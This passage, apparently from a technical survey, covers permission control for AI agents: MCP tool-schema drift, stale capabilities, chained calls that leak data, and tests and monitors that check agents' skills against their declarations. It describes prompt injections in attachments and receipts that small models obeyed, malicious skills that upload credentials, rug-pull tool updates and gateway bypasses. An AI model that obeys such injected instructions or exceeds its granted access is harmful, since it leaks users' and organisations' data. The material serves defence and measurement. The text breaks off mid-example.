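The researchers turn the condition into a rule for keeping or suspending an approval. A proxy, which is a program between the client and the server, applies it whenever a tool's definition changes. The proxy keeps the approval only if all of the following hold:

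1. The server still launches in the same way and reports the same name.
2. Nobody has relabelled one of the tool's inputs as harmless since the approval.
3. The tool's hints are no more worrying than before. For example, it has not lost a read-only label. (If the schema is identical, the checks end here, even if the description is new.)
4. The old schema contains no rules that link one input to another and no unresolved references, so the proxy can safely examine the inputs one by one.
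5. No input has appeared where the old schema accepted only declared fields. No input has become optional, started to accept an empty value or acquired a different default, and no required input has disappeared. The schema has not begun to accept undeclared fields.
6. Every value the new schema accepts for an input was acceptable under the old one. If the checker can't decide, the condition fails.

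If any check fails, the proxy hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the user approves the new version or tightens the rules for using it. Checks 5 and 6 skip inputs that the client has labelled harmless, but by default it labels none, so the user would be asked even about a new `limit` argument. The default is strict because a server's developer could otherwise give a dangerous input an innocent name.

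*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes gradual drift, in which small changes raise no alarm individually but together make a benign tool malicious. The rule addresses this for schemas. Ameur and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that if no accepted update adds authority, no series of accepted updates can add any. The proof assumes that each individual check is correct, and ensuring that was the hard part. The researchers generated 600 artificial schema changes, 330 of which added authority, and an earlier version of their rule silently accepted 27 of the 330. In 24 of these cases, the update removed an input that was required or had a default, which left the server to choose the value. The corrected rule accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 in a second set.

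The definition also misses changes in how the server uses fields that the schema already accepted. JSON schemas accept undeclared fields unless the developer forbids them, and the invented `draft_payment` schema shown earlier does not. A call with an extra `account_number` field was therefore always valid, even if the server ignored the field. If the developer later declares `account_number` and uses it as the payment's destination, the set of valid calls has not grown, so the proxy keeps the approval without prompting the user again. The rule gives real protection only if the schema the user first approved forbade undeclared fields.

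### How often do compatible updates widen access?

For a pilot study, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and recorded the tools each release offered. The packages were official reference servers and popular third-party ones, with at most 20 releases each, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between consecutive releases. Of these changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those (71%) widened at least one input. Of these 412, 167 added a field to a schema that had accepted only declared fields, and 129 made a schema start accepting undeclared fields.

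The 412 include changes to inputs like `limit`, so that count overstates the danger. A program that looks for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the compatible changes as adding or widening an authority-bearing argument. The authors then labelled the arguments by hand, confirming 66 of the 84 and finding 10 changes the program had missed. That makes 76, or 13% of the compatible changes. The true number could be higher, because they looked for misses only among newly added arguments.

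All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and two of these accounted for 62. In one, which controls mobile devices, developers added two local file paths to 37 tools. In the other, which tracks software errors, they added a choice of regional endpoint to 15 tools. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the server packages, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The pilot shows that some compatible updates widen authority in popular software, but it gives no usable rate for MCP servers in general.

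### More prompts or more missed changes

The pilot also compares the burden of different approval rules. Pinning requires new approval from the user after any change, while a compatibility rule requires it only if some old calls might stop working. The last column is partly calculated from the published counts.

| Rule | Re-approvals of existing tools | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
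| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, every input treated as sensitive | 645 | 0 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps, sensitive inputs identified by name | 413 | 138 |

The third zero is guaranteed because the rule and the count use the same definition of widening. SchemaCaps still does well here, producing about half as many questions as pinning the schema and only 28 more than the compatibility rule.

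SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule produce similar numbers of questions, but the questions are mostly different. The published counts imply that only about 220 are common to both. Nearly 400 of the compatibility rule's 617 questions concern updates that may break something but add no authority visible in the schema. A user who followed that rule would answer those questions but never be asked about the 412 widenings.

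In practice, the reduction in questions is about a quarter rather than a half, because the servers also added 907 new tools, and every rule requires approval for those. With the new tools included, SchemaCaps produces 1,552 questions and pinning the schema produces 2,104.

Nobody has measured how people respond to these prompts. Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 prompts in 21 months still encourage users to approve them without thinking, and they did not test how many a user would consider unnecessary. Third-party servers account for 605 of the 645, an average of at least 40 per package. Some of these prompts result from counting each tool separately. A client could sensibly show one prompt for the 37 tools that gained the same two file paths.

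Labelling inputs by name reduces the number of questions further, but the labeller found at most 60% of the authority-bearing arguments and missed one named `saveScript`. At the other extreme, *ETDI* (2025) proposes signed tool definitions, with a new approval for every version. This is the safest of these rules if users read each request carefully, but it may be the worst if they get so many requests that they start approving them without reading. SchemaCaps seems a better compromise than either, but the argument for it depends on how attentive users are, which the pilot could not test because it had no users.

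None of these rules helps if a tool's behaviour changes while its definition stays the same. *ETDI* gives the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that a user approves. Its provider later modifies it to search the Documents folder for financial files and upload them, without changing its name or version number. Ameur and colleagues staged a hidden change of this kind, and it got past every rule they compared, including pinning.

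Behaviour can also change without bad intent. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers repeated the same tool calls to 16 MCP servers for up to 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the responses of seven tools had drifted, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. A different response is not in itself wider access, but it does show that an unchanged version number doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour.

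### Permissions that outlast their use

An agent can have more access than it needs even if its tools never change. Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier about a missing order number and then spends an hour reading attachments from outside the company. It doesn't need `mail.send` during that hour, but an instruction hidden in an attachment could still make it send an email.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this in capability-steps. One capability that is reachable at one step when the agent doesn't need it counts as one unit of excess. It is a stale capability-step if the agent needed the capability earlier and has no remaining use for it. Over a whole workflow:

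```
excess = Σ_t |A_t \ P_t|
stale  = Σ_t |(A_t \ F_t) ∩ H_t|
```

At step t, A_t is the set of capabilities the agent can reach, and P_t is the set it needs for that step. F_t contains every capability it needs from step t to the end, and H_t contains every capability it needed before step t.

Their worked example has three steps. The agent reads an object (r), changes a configuration (c) and sends a message (m), and each step needs one capability. The count depends on the granting policy:

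| Step | Needed | Grant everything at the start | Grant on first use, never revoke | Lease for one step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | c, m early | none | none |
| 2 | c | m early, r stale | r stale | none |
| 3 | m | r, c stale | r, c stale | none |
| Total excess | | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Stale part | | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The policy that grants each capability on first use halves the excess access by not granting it too early. It leaves stale access unchanged because it doesn't revoke capabilities after they are granted.

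Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations, and added a fourth policy that gives the agent every capability in the domain. The mean excess was 117.33 capability-steps with full access, 26 when everything the task needed was granted at the start, 13 with grants on first use and 0 with leases. The stale part was 13 under every policy except leases. Limiting the agent to what the task needed therefore removed about 91 capability-steps of unnecessary access but did not reduce the stale part.

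These numbers follow from arithmetic. If each of n steps needs a new capability and nothing revokes the old ones, the stale count is 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1), or n(n − 1)/2. For workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, that gives 6, 10, 15 and 21, which average 13. The replay therefore confirms that the software counts correctly, but it doesn't measure how much stale access real agents hold, as the researchers acknowledge. The formula does show that a workflow twice as long has roughly four times the stale exposure. Real agents reuse the same few tools, so their exposure should grow more slowly.

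A small live test shows what stale access can lead to. Qwen2 7B, a small language model from 2024, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved reply contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to obey in all 12. The second message went out in all nine runs under policies without revocation and in none of the three runs with leases. All 24 runs completed the required task. But the three repetitions of each condition produced identical sequences of actions, so the test amounts to one observation per condition, with one weak model.

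The lease in these experiments relies on perfect knowledge of what each step requires. A real system would have to infer this, and the coding models that Yan and colleagues tested were poor at stating even what a whole task needed. A lease also can't protect the step that legitimately needs the capability. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to pay a bill. An attacker's message persuades the agent to use a different account, but it still calls the expected payment tool at the expected moment. The lease would be active then, so the payment would go through.

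### Permitted steps with an unpermitted result

Even with strict schemas and well-timed leases, an agent can exceed its authority through ordinary calls. This is the semantic privilege escalation mentioned earlier, which Chu defines formally as a sequence of tool calls a₁, …, aₙ for which

```
effect(a_i) is authorised for every i, but
effect(a_1 ∘ a_2 ∘ … ∘ a_n) exceeds the intended scope
```

where ∘ joins the calls into a sequence. No call exploits a software fault.

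The invoice agent could do this by accident. Say it is writing to supplier 4502 about a missing order number and wants to mention the agreed price, but looks up the wrong record:

1. `suppliers.read(4471)` returns a price of £18.50 per unit.
2. `mail.send(4502, "We have an agreed price of £18.50. Please send your order number.")`

The agent is allowed to read any supplier's record and to write to any supplier about an invoice. By doing both, it can tell one supplier what another charges. This would be a minor mistake and requires no attacker, but the office would certainly not have approved it.

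Suppose that supplier 4502 also charges £18.50 and that the agent had looked up the right record. The second call would be identical, and it would be proper. The first call is also proper when the agent is writing to supplier 4471. A check that examines each call alone has to treat identical calls the same way, so it must either allow both steps of the bad sequence or block a call that legitimate work requires. Better judgement about single calls can't fix this, because the only difference is where the price came from.

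Two experiments show agents producing such sequences. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary. Each call is authorised, but together they send salary data outside the company. Across 56 adversarial tasks built around failures of this kind, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of attempts, depending on which of five models ran the agent. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary office use.

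An agent can exceed the access a user agreed to even when no attacker is involved. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible on its own but the user had set a limit on the total. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60, which is no measurable improvement. With a guard that kept a running total, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

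A running total works for amounts, but protecting the supplier's price requires tracking where data came from. Jiang and colleagues attach a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When the agent combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations that appear on all their lists. For example, supplier 4471's price might be allowed to go only to the accounts office and supplier 4471, while the standard wording of the email may go anywhere. An email containing both may go only to the accounts office and supplier 4471, so the proxy blocks it if the agent tries to send it to supplier 4502. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this method reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to between 0% and 4.8%.

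Some violations don't appear even in a complete record of one run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers ten o'clock when the conflicting appointment is routine, and eleven when the appointment is a confidential interview, its choice of slot reveals why the user is busy, but the violation is visible only when the two runs are compared. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this kind.

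### Whose intended scope?

Chu's definition depends on an "intended scope", and hardly anybody writes one down. The administrator of the invoice agent granted five API permissions and probably never considered whether suppliers might see each other's prices. Without a written scope, it is hard to say what the sequence exceeded. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) acknowledges a further difficulty, which is that an agent should infer helpful steps without inventing new authority, but many useful tasks require it to interpret an ambiguous request.

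The objection is strong against labelling a particular run as a violation. Two reasonable reviewers could disagree about the label, and a monitor that depends on it would be open to the same dispute. The objection is weaker against the argument about checking single calls, because any limit on where information may go creates cases that look the same at the level of one call. Pandey, Jain and colleagues make the same point about their proof. Stating what a purpose allows can take substantial human judgement, and a mistake changes which disclosures count as violations, but no choice of limits makes a leak like the scheduling assistant's visible in a single run.

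An organisation does not have to describe its whole intention, either. One sentence, "A supplier's prices may go only to that supplier", would have caught the blunder. It is hard to think of enough such sentences and get them right. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says a decision on a call should take into account the authority behind it, the scope of the task, limits on the data and conditions of time. Someone has to write the rules for each of these. When Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the files that describe tools and data to their system, expert versions blocked every attack, and versions written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive versions blocked 27.3%, and half of the harmless tasks failed.

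The office can sometimes decide what it never wrote down when the agent is about to act. The *Lifecycle* survey recommends replacing a bare "continue?" with a confirmation that describes the real effect, including the recipients and the attachment. A clerk who saw the draft to supplier 4502 might stop it. But this adds another prompt to those the clerk already has to answer, and the clerk would have to recognise that £18.50 is someone else's price.

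## How can a declaration be tested before the agent is deployed?

Before deployment, a tester can give an agent invented tasks, record what it does and compare the record with the declaration. Choosing the tasks is difficult because tasks based only on the declaration rarely trigger behaviour it leaves out. The more thorough methods therefore start with a reading of the code, then create the conditions in which an undeclared action would happen. They also have to separate the actions a skill causes from those the agent would have taken anyway.

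### Probing the edges of an agent card

AgentTrust, the open-source program that Red Hat described in August 2026, uses an agent card to write three kinds of test request, or probe. The example card is for a weather agent with one skill, looking up current conditions for cities. An in-scope probe asks for something the card offers, such as the weather in Paris. An out-of-scope probe asks for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting. A near miss uses the card's vocabulary but asks for something the card doesn't offer, such as last winter's snowfall in Boston, which is about weather but not current conditions.

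AgentTrust sends each probe as a user message. A language model acting as judge then rates the reply from 0 to 1, using a different rubric for each kind of probe. If the tester has access to the agent's internals, AgentTrust also retrieves the trace and checks which tools the agent called. It identifies the agent's usual tools from the in-scope probes, and the judge decides whether each tool fits a skill on the card.

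The trace can lower the text score but never raise it:

- If the trace shows no violation, the text score stands.
- If the agent used a declared tool on a request outside its scope, AgentTrust halves the score.
- If the agent answered an in-scope request without calling any tool, the probe scores zero, because the card implies live data.
- If the agent used an undeclared tool on any probe, its trust score for the whole test is zero.

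Here is how three probes might score. The text scores are invented, and the example halves the near miss's score as if that probe were out of scope.

| Probe | Text score | Tools in the trace | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Paris | 0.9 | `get_weather` | 0.9 |
| Schedule a meeting (agent refuses) | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |
| Last winter's snow in Boston (agent tries to answer) | 0.4 | `get_weather` | 0.2 |

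The simple average is 0.70, although Red Hat doesn't say how AgentTrust combines the probes. If the agent had answered the Paris question from memory, that probe would have scored zero and the average would have fallen to 0.40. If it had opened a calendar with an undeclared tool before refusing to schedule the meeting, the whole test would have scored zero, even though a tester who saw only the text would have given the refusal full marks.

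The rule about undeclared tools is defensible, but it lets a single mistake by the judge reduce an agent's score to zero. If the judge wrongly rejects one legitimate tool in a hundred, an agent with 30 legitimate tools has a 26% chance of scoring zero (1 − 0.99³⁰, if the mistakes are independent).

Red Hat acknowledges that the judge and the agent may share the same weaknesses, and that a hostile agent could write replies that exploit the judge's biases. If an agent has dozens of tools, the in-scope probes may miss some legitimate ones. AgentTrust also tests only single exchanges. Red Hat reports that violations cluster at near misses, which is plausible, but it doesn't say how many agents or probes it used, so we can't tell how well the method works.

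A more basic limitation is that AgentTrust generates its probes from the card. The invoice agent described earlier sends mail when an invoice lacks an order number, and nothing on its card would lead a tester to try such an invoice. The agent could pass every probe without calling `mail.send`.

The trace also leaves out some of what an agent does. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that when an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the agent's own record contains one command and none of the files or hosts involved. Likewise, AgentTrust would not flag a `get_weather` tool that also sent the user's location to a stranger.

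### Running the same task with and without the skill

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes its tests from the skill's own files. The program looks for "capability drift", meaning actions a skill performs but doesn't need for its advertised purpose.

The first step is to write a capability contract, which lists the resources, operations, targets and output that the advertised task requires. The contract is based on the skill's description, the user's inputs and the deployer's policy. A permission that the skill's author requests goes into the contract only if the task needs it. This avoids relying on the `allowed-tools` line. Most skills lack that line, and most authors who include it get it wrong.

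The program then searches the instructions and scripts for anything that might exceed the contract, and writes a test plan for each case it finds. Each plan describes the possible trigger, the action, why it would be excessive and what evidence would show that the action was completed. A language model discards any plan that the cited code doesn't support.

Many hidden actions need a trigger. For example, a script that steals passwords does nothing in a folder without passwords, so the program prepares two environments. One contains only what the task requires. The other, which the researchers call a honey world, also contains the smallest decoy that could set off the suspected action, such as a fake credentials file. The program runs the task in each environment with and without the skill, starting from the same state each time.

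Suppose the `invoice-intake` skill shown earlier had a script that looked for a file of bank logins and uploaded it. The four runs might record this:

| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice only | Lists the folder, reads the invoice | Lists the folder, reads the invoice, runs `pdftotext` |
| Invoice and decoy logins | Lists the folder, reads the invoice | Lists the folder, reads the invoice, runs `pdftotext`, reads the decoy, uploads the decoy |

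If E(w, s) is the set of completed effects in environment w under skill condition s, the comparison is a subtraction:

```
Δ_w = E(w, with skill) − E(w, without skill)
```

When only the invoice is present, Δ contains just `pdftotext`, which the advertised task requires. When the decoy is also present, Δ includes the reading and the upload as well. Neither result includes the folder listing, because the agent lists the folder even without the skill. Without the control runs, a tester might have thought the skill was listing the folder to search for passwords.

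An effect that survives the subtraction counts only if it finished and the skill's files explain it. Failed commands and the agent's own account of what it did don't count. If the effect may be legitimate, another review checks whether the task needs it. The verdict is "unsafe" if at least one effect outside the contract remains, and "no verified violation" if every required test finished without one. If a test never reached the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved", because the skill may still be unsafe.

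One of the researchers' cases is a skill called Oura Briefing. According to its documentation, it deletes temporary files only after the user confirms, but its cleanup script doesn't check for confirmation. The researchers' program put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was in use, and a repeat gave the same result. The declaration was clearly false, although the program's label, "malicious", seems strong for a script that empties a temporary folder.

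### How much does the control run add?

Li and colleagues tested the program on three collections of skills. On SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench, which mix harmful and clean skills, it caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged few clean ones. It was slightly less accurate than one of its rivals on MalSkillBench, but much more accurate when the researchers disguised harmful skills by rewriting their instructions or rearranging their code. The table compares the program with two scanners that inspect a skill's files without running it. It uses the version of Cisco's Skill Scanner that adds a language model and the version of Skill Vetter that runs on the OpenClaw agent. Each cell gives the share of harmful skills caught, then the share of clean skills flagged.

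| Program | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench | Four kinds of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.1%, 4.2% | 94.7%, 2.3% | 76–100%, 0–18% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 97.0%, 53.7% | 96.2%, 38.8% | 28–98%, 8–28% |
| Skill Vetter | 97.5%, 49.5% | 98.7%, 3.9% | 0–22%, 0–32% |

Skill Vetter's collapse is the best evidence here for testing a skill by running it. A script that steals a file can look completely different after a rewrite, but it still has to read the file and send it somewhere. However, running skills takes a lot of time and compute. On 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took two minutes per skill and used about 60 times as much model input as Skill Vetter.

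On the third collection, HarmfulSkillBench, the program caught 99.5%. This result is weaker evidence that the program can detect false declarations, because TrustAIRLab built the collection to test whether models refuse skills that describe harmful capabilities. Those descriptions disclose the harm, so they aren't false in that respect.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also favours methods that run the skill. Of its 3,944 malicious skills, 3,214 were included only because their harmful behaviour had already occurred in a sandbox. It therefore contains few malicious skills that do no harm in a sandbox, which are the ones a sandbox test would miss. Scores may also fall on skills from a new source. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different collection that combines 13 sources, found that detectors did substantially worse on sources they hadn't encountered.

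There is also a problem with the comparison between programs. Given a program's precision P, the share R of harmful skills it caught and the share F of clean skills it flagged, anyone can calculate how many harmful skills the test contained per clean one:

```
harmful / clean = (F × P) / (R × (1 − P))
```

On SkillTrustBench, this gives a ratio of harmful to benign skills of about 1.05 for SkillSentry and 2.36 for Cisco's scanner, so the two programs can't have been scored on the same set. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) released the benchmark with 5,520 cases, which *SKILLLITE* (2026) breaks down into 2,863 malicious, 1,643 benign and 1,014 suspicious. Counting the suspicious cases as harmful gives exactly 2.36. The rivals' scores therefore seem to cover the full benchmark and SkillSentry's only part of it, possibly because SkillSentry's scores leave out skills with an "unresolved" verdict. If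 so, its true detection rate is lower than 96%, perhaps by a lot, but Li and colleagues don't report how many verdicts were unresolved.

The researchers removed components one at a time to measure what each contributes. Without the control run, the share of clean skills flagged rose from an average of 3.24% to 10%. An increase makes sense, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 50 clean skills, five of them flagged, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Detection on SkillTrustBench also fell from 96% to 76%, which is odd, since removing a filter shouldn't make a detector miss more. Perhaps the smaller sample was harder. Removing the final check appears to have a much larger effect, with 34% of clean skills flagged, but that average is consistent with two false alarms among 11 clean skills in one collection and one among two in the other.

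The argument for a control run doesn't depend on those numbers, because agents often do things nobody asked for. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with a coding agent. In 18% of the tasks that passed their tests in all three runs, the agent did something unrelated to the task. Someone looking at a single run could easily blame whatever skill was loaded for such actions.

Because of the same unpredictability, one control run may not be enough. Suppose an agent takes some irrelevant action in 20% of runs, whether or not the skill is loaded. In 16% of paired runs (0.2 × 0.8), the action will appear with the skill but not in the control, and the subtraction will wrongly attribute it to the skill. Requiring the same result from a second, independent pair reduces this to 2.6%. SkillSentry's replays and its requirement for an explanation in the code both help prevent this error.

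A control can also expose over-declaration. *TRUSS* (2026), a system that generates skills automatically, uses the same pairing to check whether a skill delivers its declared outcome. If the agent does just as well with an empty skill, the declaration has little support.

### The same action under two tasks

SkillSentry gives one verdict for a whole skill, but an action can be necessary for one request and excessive for the next. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a skill for analysing code repositories. In task A, the user wants an analysis that includes details of the computer and wants the report synchronised to an outside service. In task B, the user wants only a local summary of risky changes.

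| Action | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Read recent changes to the code | Justified | Justified |
| Collect details of the computer | Justified | Excessive |
| Send the report to the outside service | Justified | Excessive |

No single list of permissions fits both tasks. One that includes the outside service is too broad for task B, and one without it breaks task A. The researchers therefore define excess relative to a user's request p. An action a, if it is of a sensitive type such as running a command or sending data, is over-privileged when

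```
not Auth(a, p)  or  Unnecessary(a, p)
```

Auth means the request authorizes the action, including its target and destination. An action is unnecessary if the agent can complete the task without it.

Their program, SkillScope, tests the second condition by disabling the action. It maps the skill's instructions and code into a graph and marks the actions that look out of place. For each one, it follows the graph to find tasks that would lead to the action, and writes a user request for each task. Then it runs the skill twice, once intact and once with only that action disabled. A language model compares the two runs and decides whether the second still achieved the user's goal. This shows whether the task depends on the action, whereas SkillSentry's control removes the whole skill to show what the skill causes.

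Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. Its test runs reduced the number of acceptable actions it marked as excessive from 129 to 21, while the number of truly excessive actions it caught fell only from 281 to 279, out of 289.

Removing one action at a time can't show that a skill needs at least one of two actions that get the same information. For example, an invoice skill might check a supplier's bank details in both the supplier database and an old email. The payment draft is still correct if either check is disabled, so each counts as unnecessary, but the draft fails if both are disabled. A reviewer who revoked every action listed as unnecessary would therefore break the skill. Some actions, such as a backup before an edit, are also worth keeping even though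 the task would succeed without them.

The researchers then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It marked 8,328 for testing and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. Of the 16,743 requests it generated, 7,033 (42%) triggered an excessive action. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because SkillScope generated every request specifically to reach an action it had already flagged as potentially excessive.

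When the researchers checked 300 of the 6,590 flagged skills by hand, about 94% were valid, which suggests a lower rate of false alarms than in the smaller test. If SkillScope had flagged 6% of clean skills, as it did in that test, around 3,700 to 3,900 of the flags would have been false alarms, more than half the total. The most likely explanation is that the labelled skills in the smaller test were unusually difficult. The researchers selected them to cover many kinds of operation, whereas a large part of any marketplace is written guidance with nothing to flag. Nobody checked the 61,722 skills that SkillScope passed, so the true share of over-privileged skills could be higher than 9.6%.

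SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the request calls for it. In the labelled set, this reduced the number of excessive actions, counted once per task, from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When the researchers removed the same actions entirely, only 144 of the 249 tasks could finish. Some of those tasks may have failed because the removal broke other code that was intertwined with the actions. The result still supports the idea that many of these actions are excessive for one request and useful for another.

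### Reading the code or running it

SkillScope runs only the skills that already look suspicious on paper, which saves money but prevents it from finding surprises in the rest. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills, whatever the static analysis (inspection of the files without running them) had found. The two methods disagreed about most of the skills that either one flagged:

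| Flagged by | Risk | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 978 | 11 |
| Static analysis only | 1,653 | 292 |
| Sandbox run only | 708 | 33 |
| Either method | 3,339 | 336 |

"Risk" here means serious exposure if something goes wrong, and "threat" means signs of malicious intent. Of the skills that either method flagged for risk, static analysis flagged 79% and the sandbox runs flagged half. If the two methods had worked independently, about 703 skills would have been flagged by both. The actual number was 978, so the overlap is only modestly larger than chance would produce.

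This is partly because static analysis and sandbox runs detect different faults. Static analysis found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while the sandbox runs found them in one. A dependency without a fixed version is visible in the text, but nothing unusual happens when it loads. The sandbox runs were better at detecting problems that spread beyond the component where they began, finding them in 730 skills compared with 526 for static analysis.

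Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the difference between reading a skill's files and running it. One company's models read the files, and another company's model judged most of the traces. About 530 skills had no recorded judge for their trace, which could have put some of them in the "static analysis only" row. The scanner's verdicts also vary between scans. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict.

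The earlier figure for observed shell use, about one skill in twelve compared with the half that appeared capable of it, may be an artefact. The records show shell use for exactly 518 skills and reads of environment variables for exactly 518, which is also the number of skills in the batch whose files a different model read. If these are the same skills, the figure may reflect how the researchers recorded that batch rather than how skills behave. It also seems too low, because the process records show package managers or installers running alongside 1,105 skills, and agents usually start those from a shell.

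Whatever the correct figure, a single run gives only a lower bound, because it follows one path through the skill. If an action occurs in a fraction q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

A tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in one run out of ten. If the action's trigger is absent from the test environment, no number of runs will reveal it. Pandey and colleagues' sandbox, for example, had no open internet connection, so a skill that downloads its instructions before acting would have received none.

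SkillSentry's results show how much the trigger matters. When it ran tests without reading the code to guide them, it caught two of 25 harmful skills in one collection and one of 25 in the other. It caught 20 and 21 by reading the code alone, though it also wrongly flagged three clean skills in the first collection and one in the second. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A clean result from an undirected test run is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

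An uncontrolled run doesn't give even a lower bound on what a skill causes, as opposed to what it can do, because the record may include the agent's own actions. Most of Pandey and colleagues' runs had no control, probably because a control doubles the number of runs and, they say, cost already limited how many skills they could scan. Instead, they discarded any tool or process that appeared with at least half of the skills, assuming it belonged to the agent. This avoids the extra runs but makes mistakes in both directions. If the agent does something on its own in 40% of runs, the action stays in the record and is wrongly attributed to the skills. If most skills really do cause an action, it is discarded.

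A tester with limited money should therefore read every skill and save controlled runs for actions that can't be settled by reading. This would still miss some of the 708 skills that only the sandbox runs flagged, though nobody has checked how many of those flags were correct. Running a random sample of the apparently harmless skills with controls would help estimate how many problems the reading misses.

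Even a careful test applies only to the code that was tested. Of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency on other software, 2,830 left at least one dependency without a fixed version. Such a skill can pass every test and later load different code, even if its author changes nothing.

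## How is a running agent's activity compared with its declaration?

To compare a running agent with its declaration, a monitor translates each recorded event into the declaration's vocabulary, filters out the actions that the declaration covers and handles the rest. Unlike a test before deployment, this comparison uses real tasks and whatever version of the software is running. The result depends heavily on where the monitor records events, because a single shell command in a log of tool calls can correspond to a dozen actions in the operating system.

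### Where to record activity

| Recording point | What it shows | What it misses | Tracing an event to its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own trace | Tool calls, their results and sometimes the model's reasoning | What scripts and other programs do once a call has started them | Easy to link to a task, if the agent's software is honest |
| Log at a gateway | Each tool call and its arguments | Effects inside a tool, and anything that bypasses the gateway | Good if every session has its own identifier |
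| API provider's audit log | Actions on that provider's service, by whatever route | Everything elsewhere, including the local computer | Leads to an account or role, which several agents may share |
| System calls and network traffic | Programs started, files opened, hosts contacted | The contents of encrypted traffic, and what happens on remote services | Leads to a process and a system user, but not to a task |

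The agent's own trace is the easiest of these to obtain, since most harnesses already keep one, but its smallest unit is a single action. In one run that Bühler and colleagues recorded, the agent executed a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The trace contained one action, while the system-level record contained 35 connections. Nothing improper happened in that run, but the upload of private keys described earlier would leave an equally short entry in the trace.

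A gateway is a proxy that tool calls pass through. It can refuse a call before anything runs, and a hijacked model can't edit the gateway's log. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, which includes a gateway between the agent's software and its model. During testing with a framework called DeepAgents, a component that runs shell commands locally bypassed the gateway. It returned a list of real files on the host, but no tool call reached the gateway.

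An API provider's audit log covers actions on the service even if they arrived by an unexpected route. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, keeps one called CloudTrail, which links activity to a user or a role. If three agents share a role, investigators need further evidence to tell which one acted.

System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a host. They show what a script does but not what happens on a remote service. When the invoice agent described earlier uses `mail.read` and then `mail.send`, the operating system may record only two encrypted connections to the same mail server. Monitoring this agent therefore requires system calls to record what the shell command does, and a gateway or provider log to tell the two mail calls apart.

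Attributing actions to the agent is hardest on a computer that it shares with its user. The agent normally runs under the user's account, so a record that the account opened a file doesn't show which of them opened it. A monitor can avoid this problem by giving each task its own virtual machine or by attaching a task identifier to every process and API call.

### The conformance check

The systems described below each implement some part of the following procedure, which computes the actions in O − D and then considers their context:

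```
n     = normalise(event)     actor, action, target, time, outcome
C     = classes(n)           one event can belong to several
extra = C − D                D is the declared set

attach the task and the user's authority, then:

block   if the user has no authority for the action,
        or it is both undeclared and outside the task
alert   if it is undeclared or outside the task, but not both
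allow   otherwise
```

Normalising converts every record to the same form and merges duplicates. For example, one email could appear in the gateway's log, in the mail provider's log and as a network connection, but the monitor should count it once. Mapping events to classes is easy for API names and harder for shell commands.

A declaration covers all of an agent's work, so the task and the user's authority also matter. The invoice agent may read any supplier's record, but a clerk's question about one supplier gives it no reason to open another's. When to alert and when to block is a policy choice, and a cautious office might block everything undeclared.

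Suppose a clerk asks the agent to process an invoice from supplier 4471. For this example, the declaration covers the three declared APIs, reading the invoice file and running `pdftotext`. The gateway records six calls:

```
1  mail.read(invoice from supplier 4471)
2  bash("./convert.sh invoice.pdf")
3  suppliers.read(4471)
4  suppliers.read(4502)
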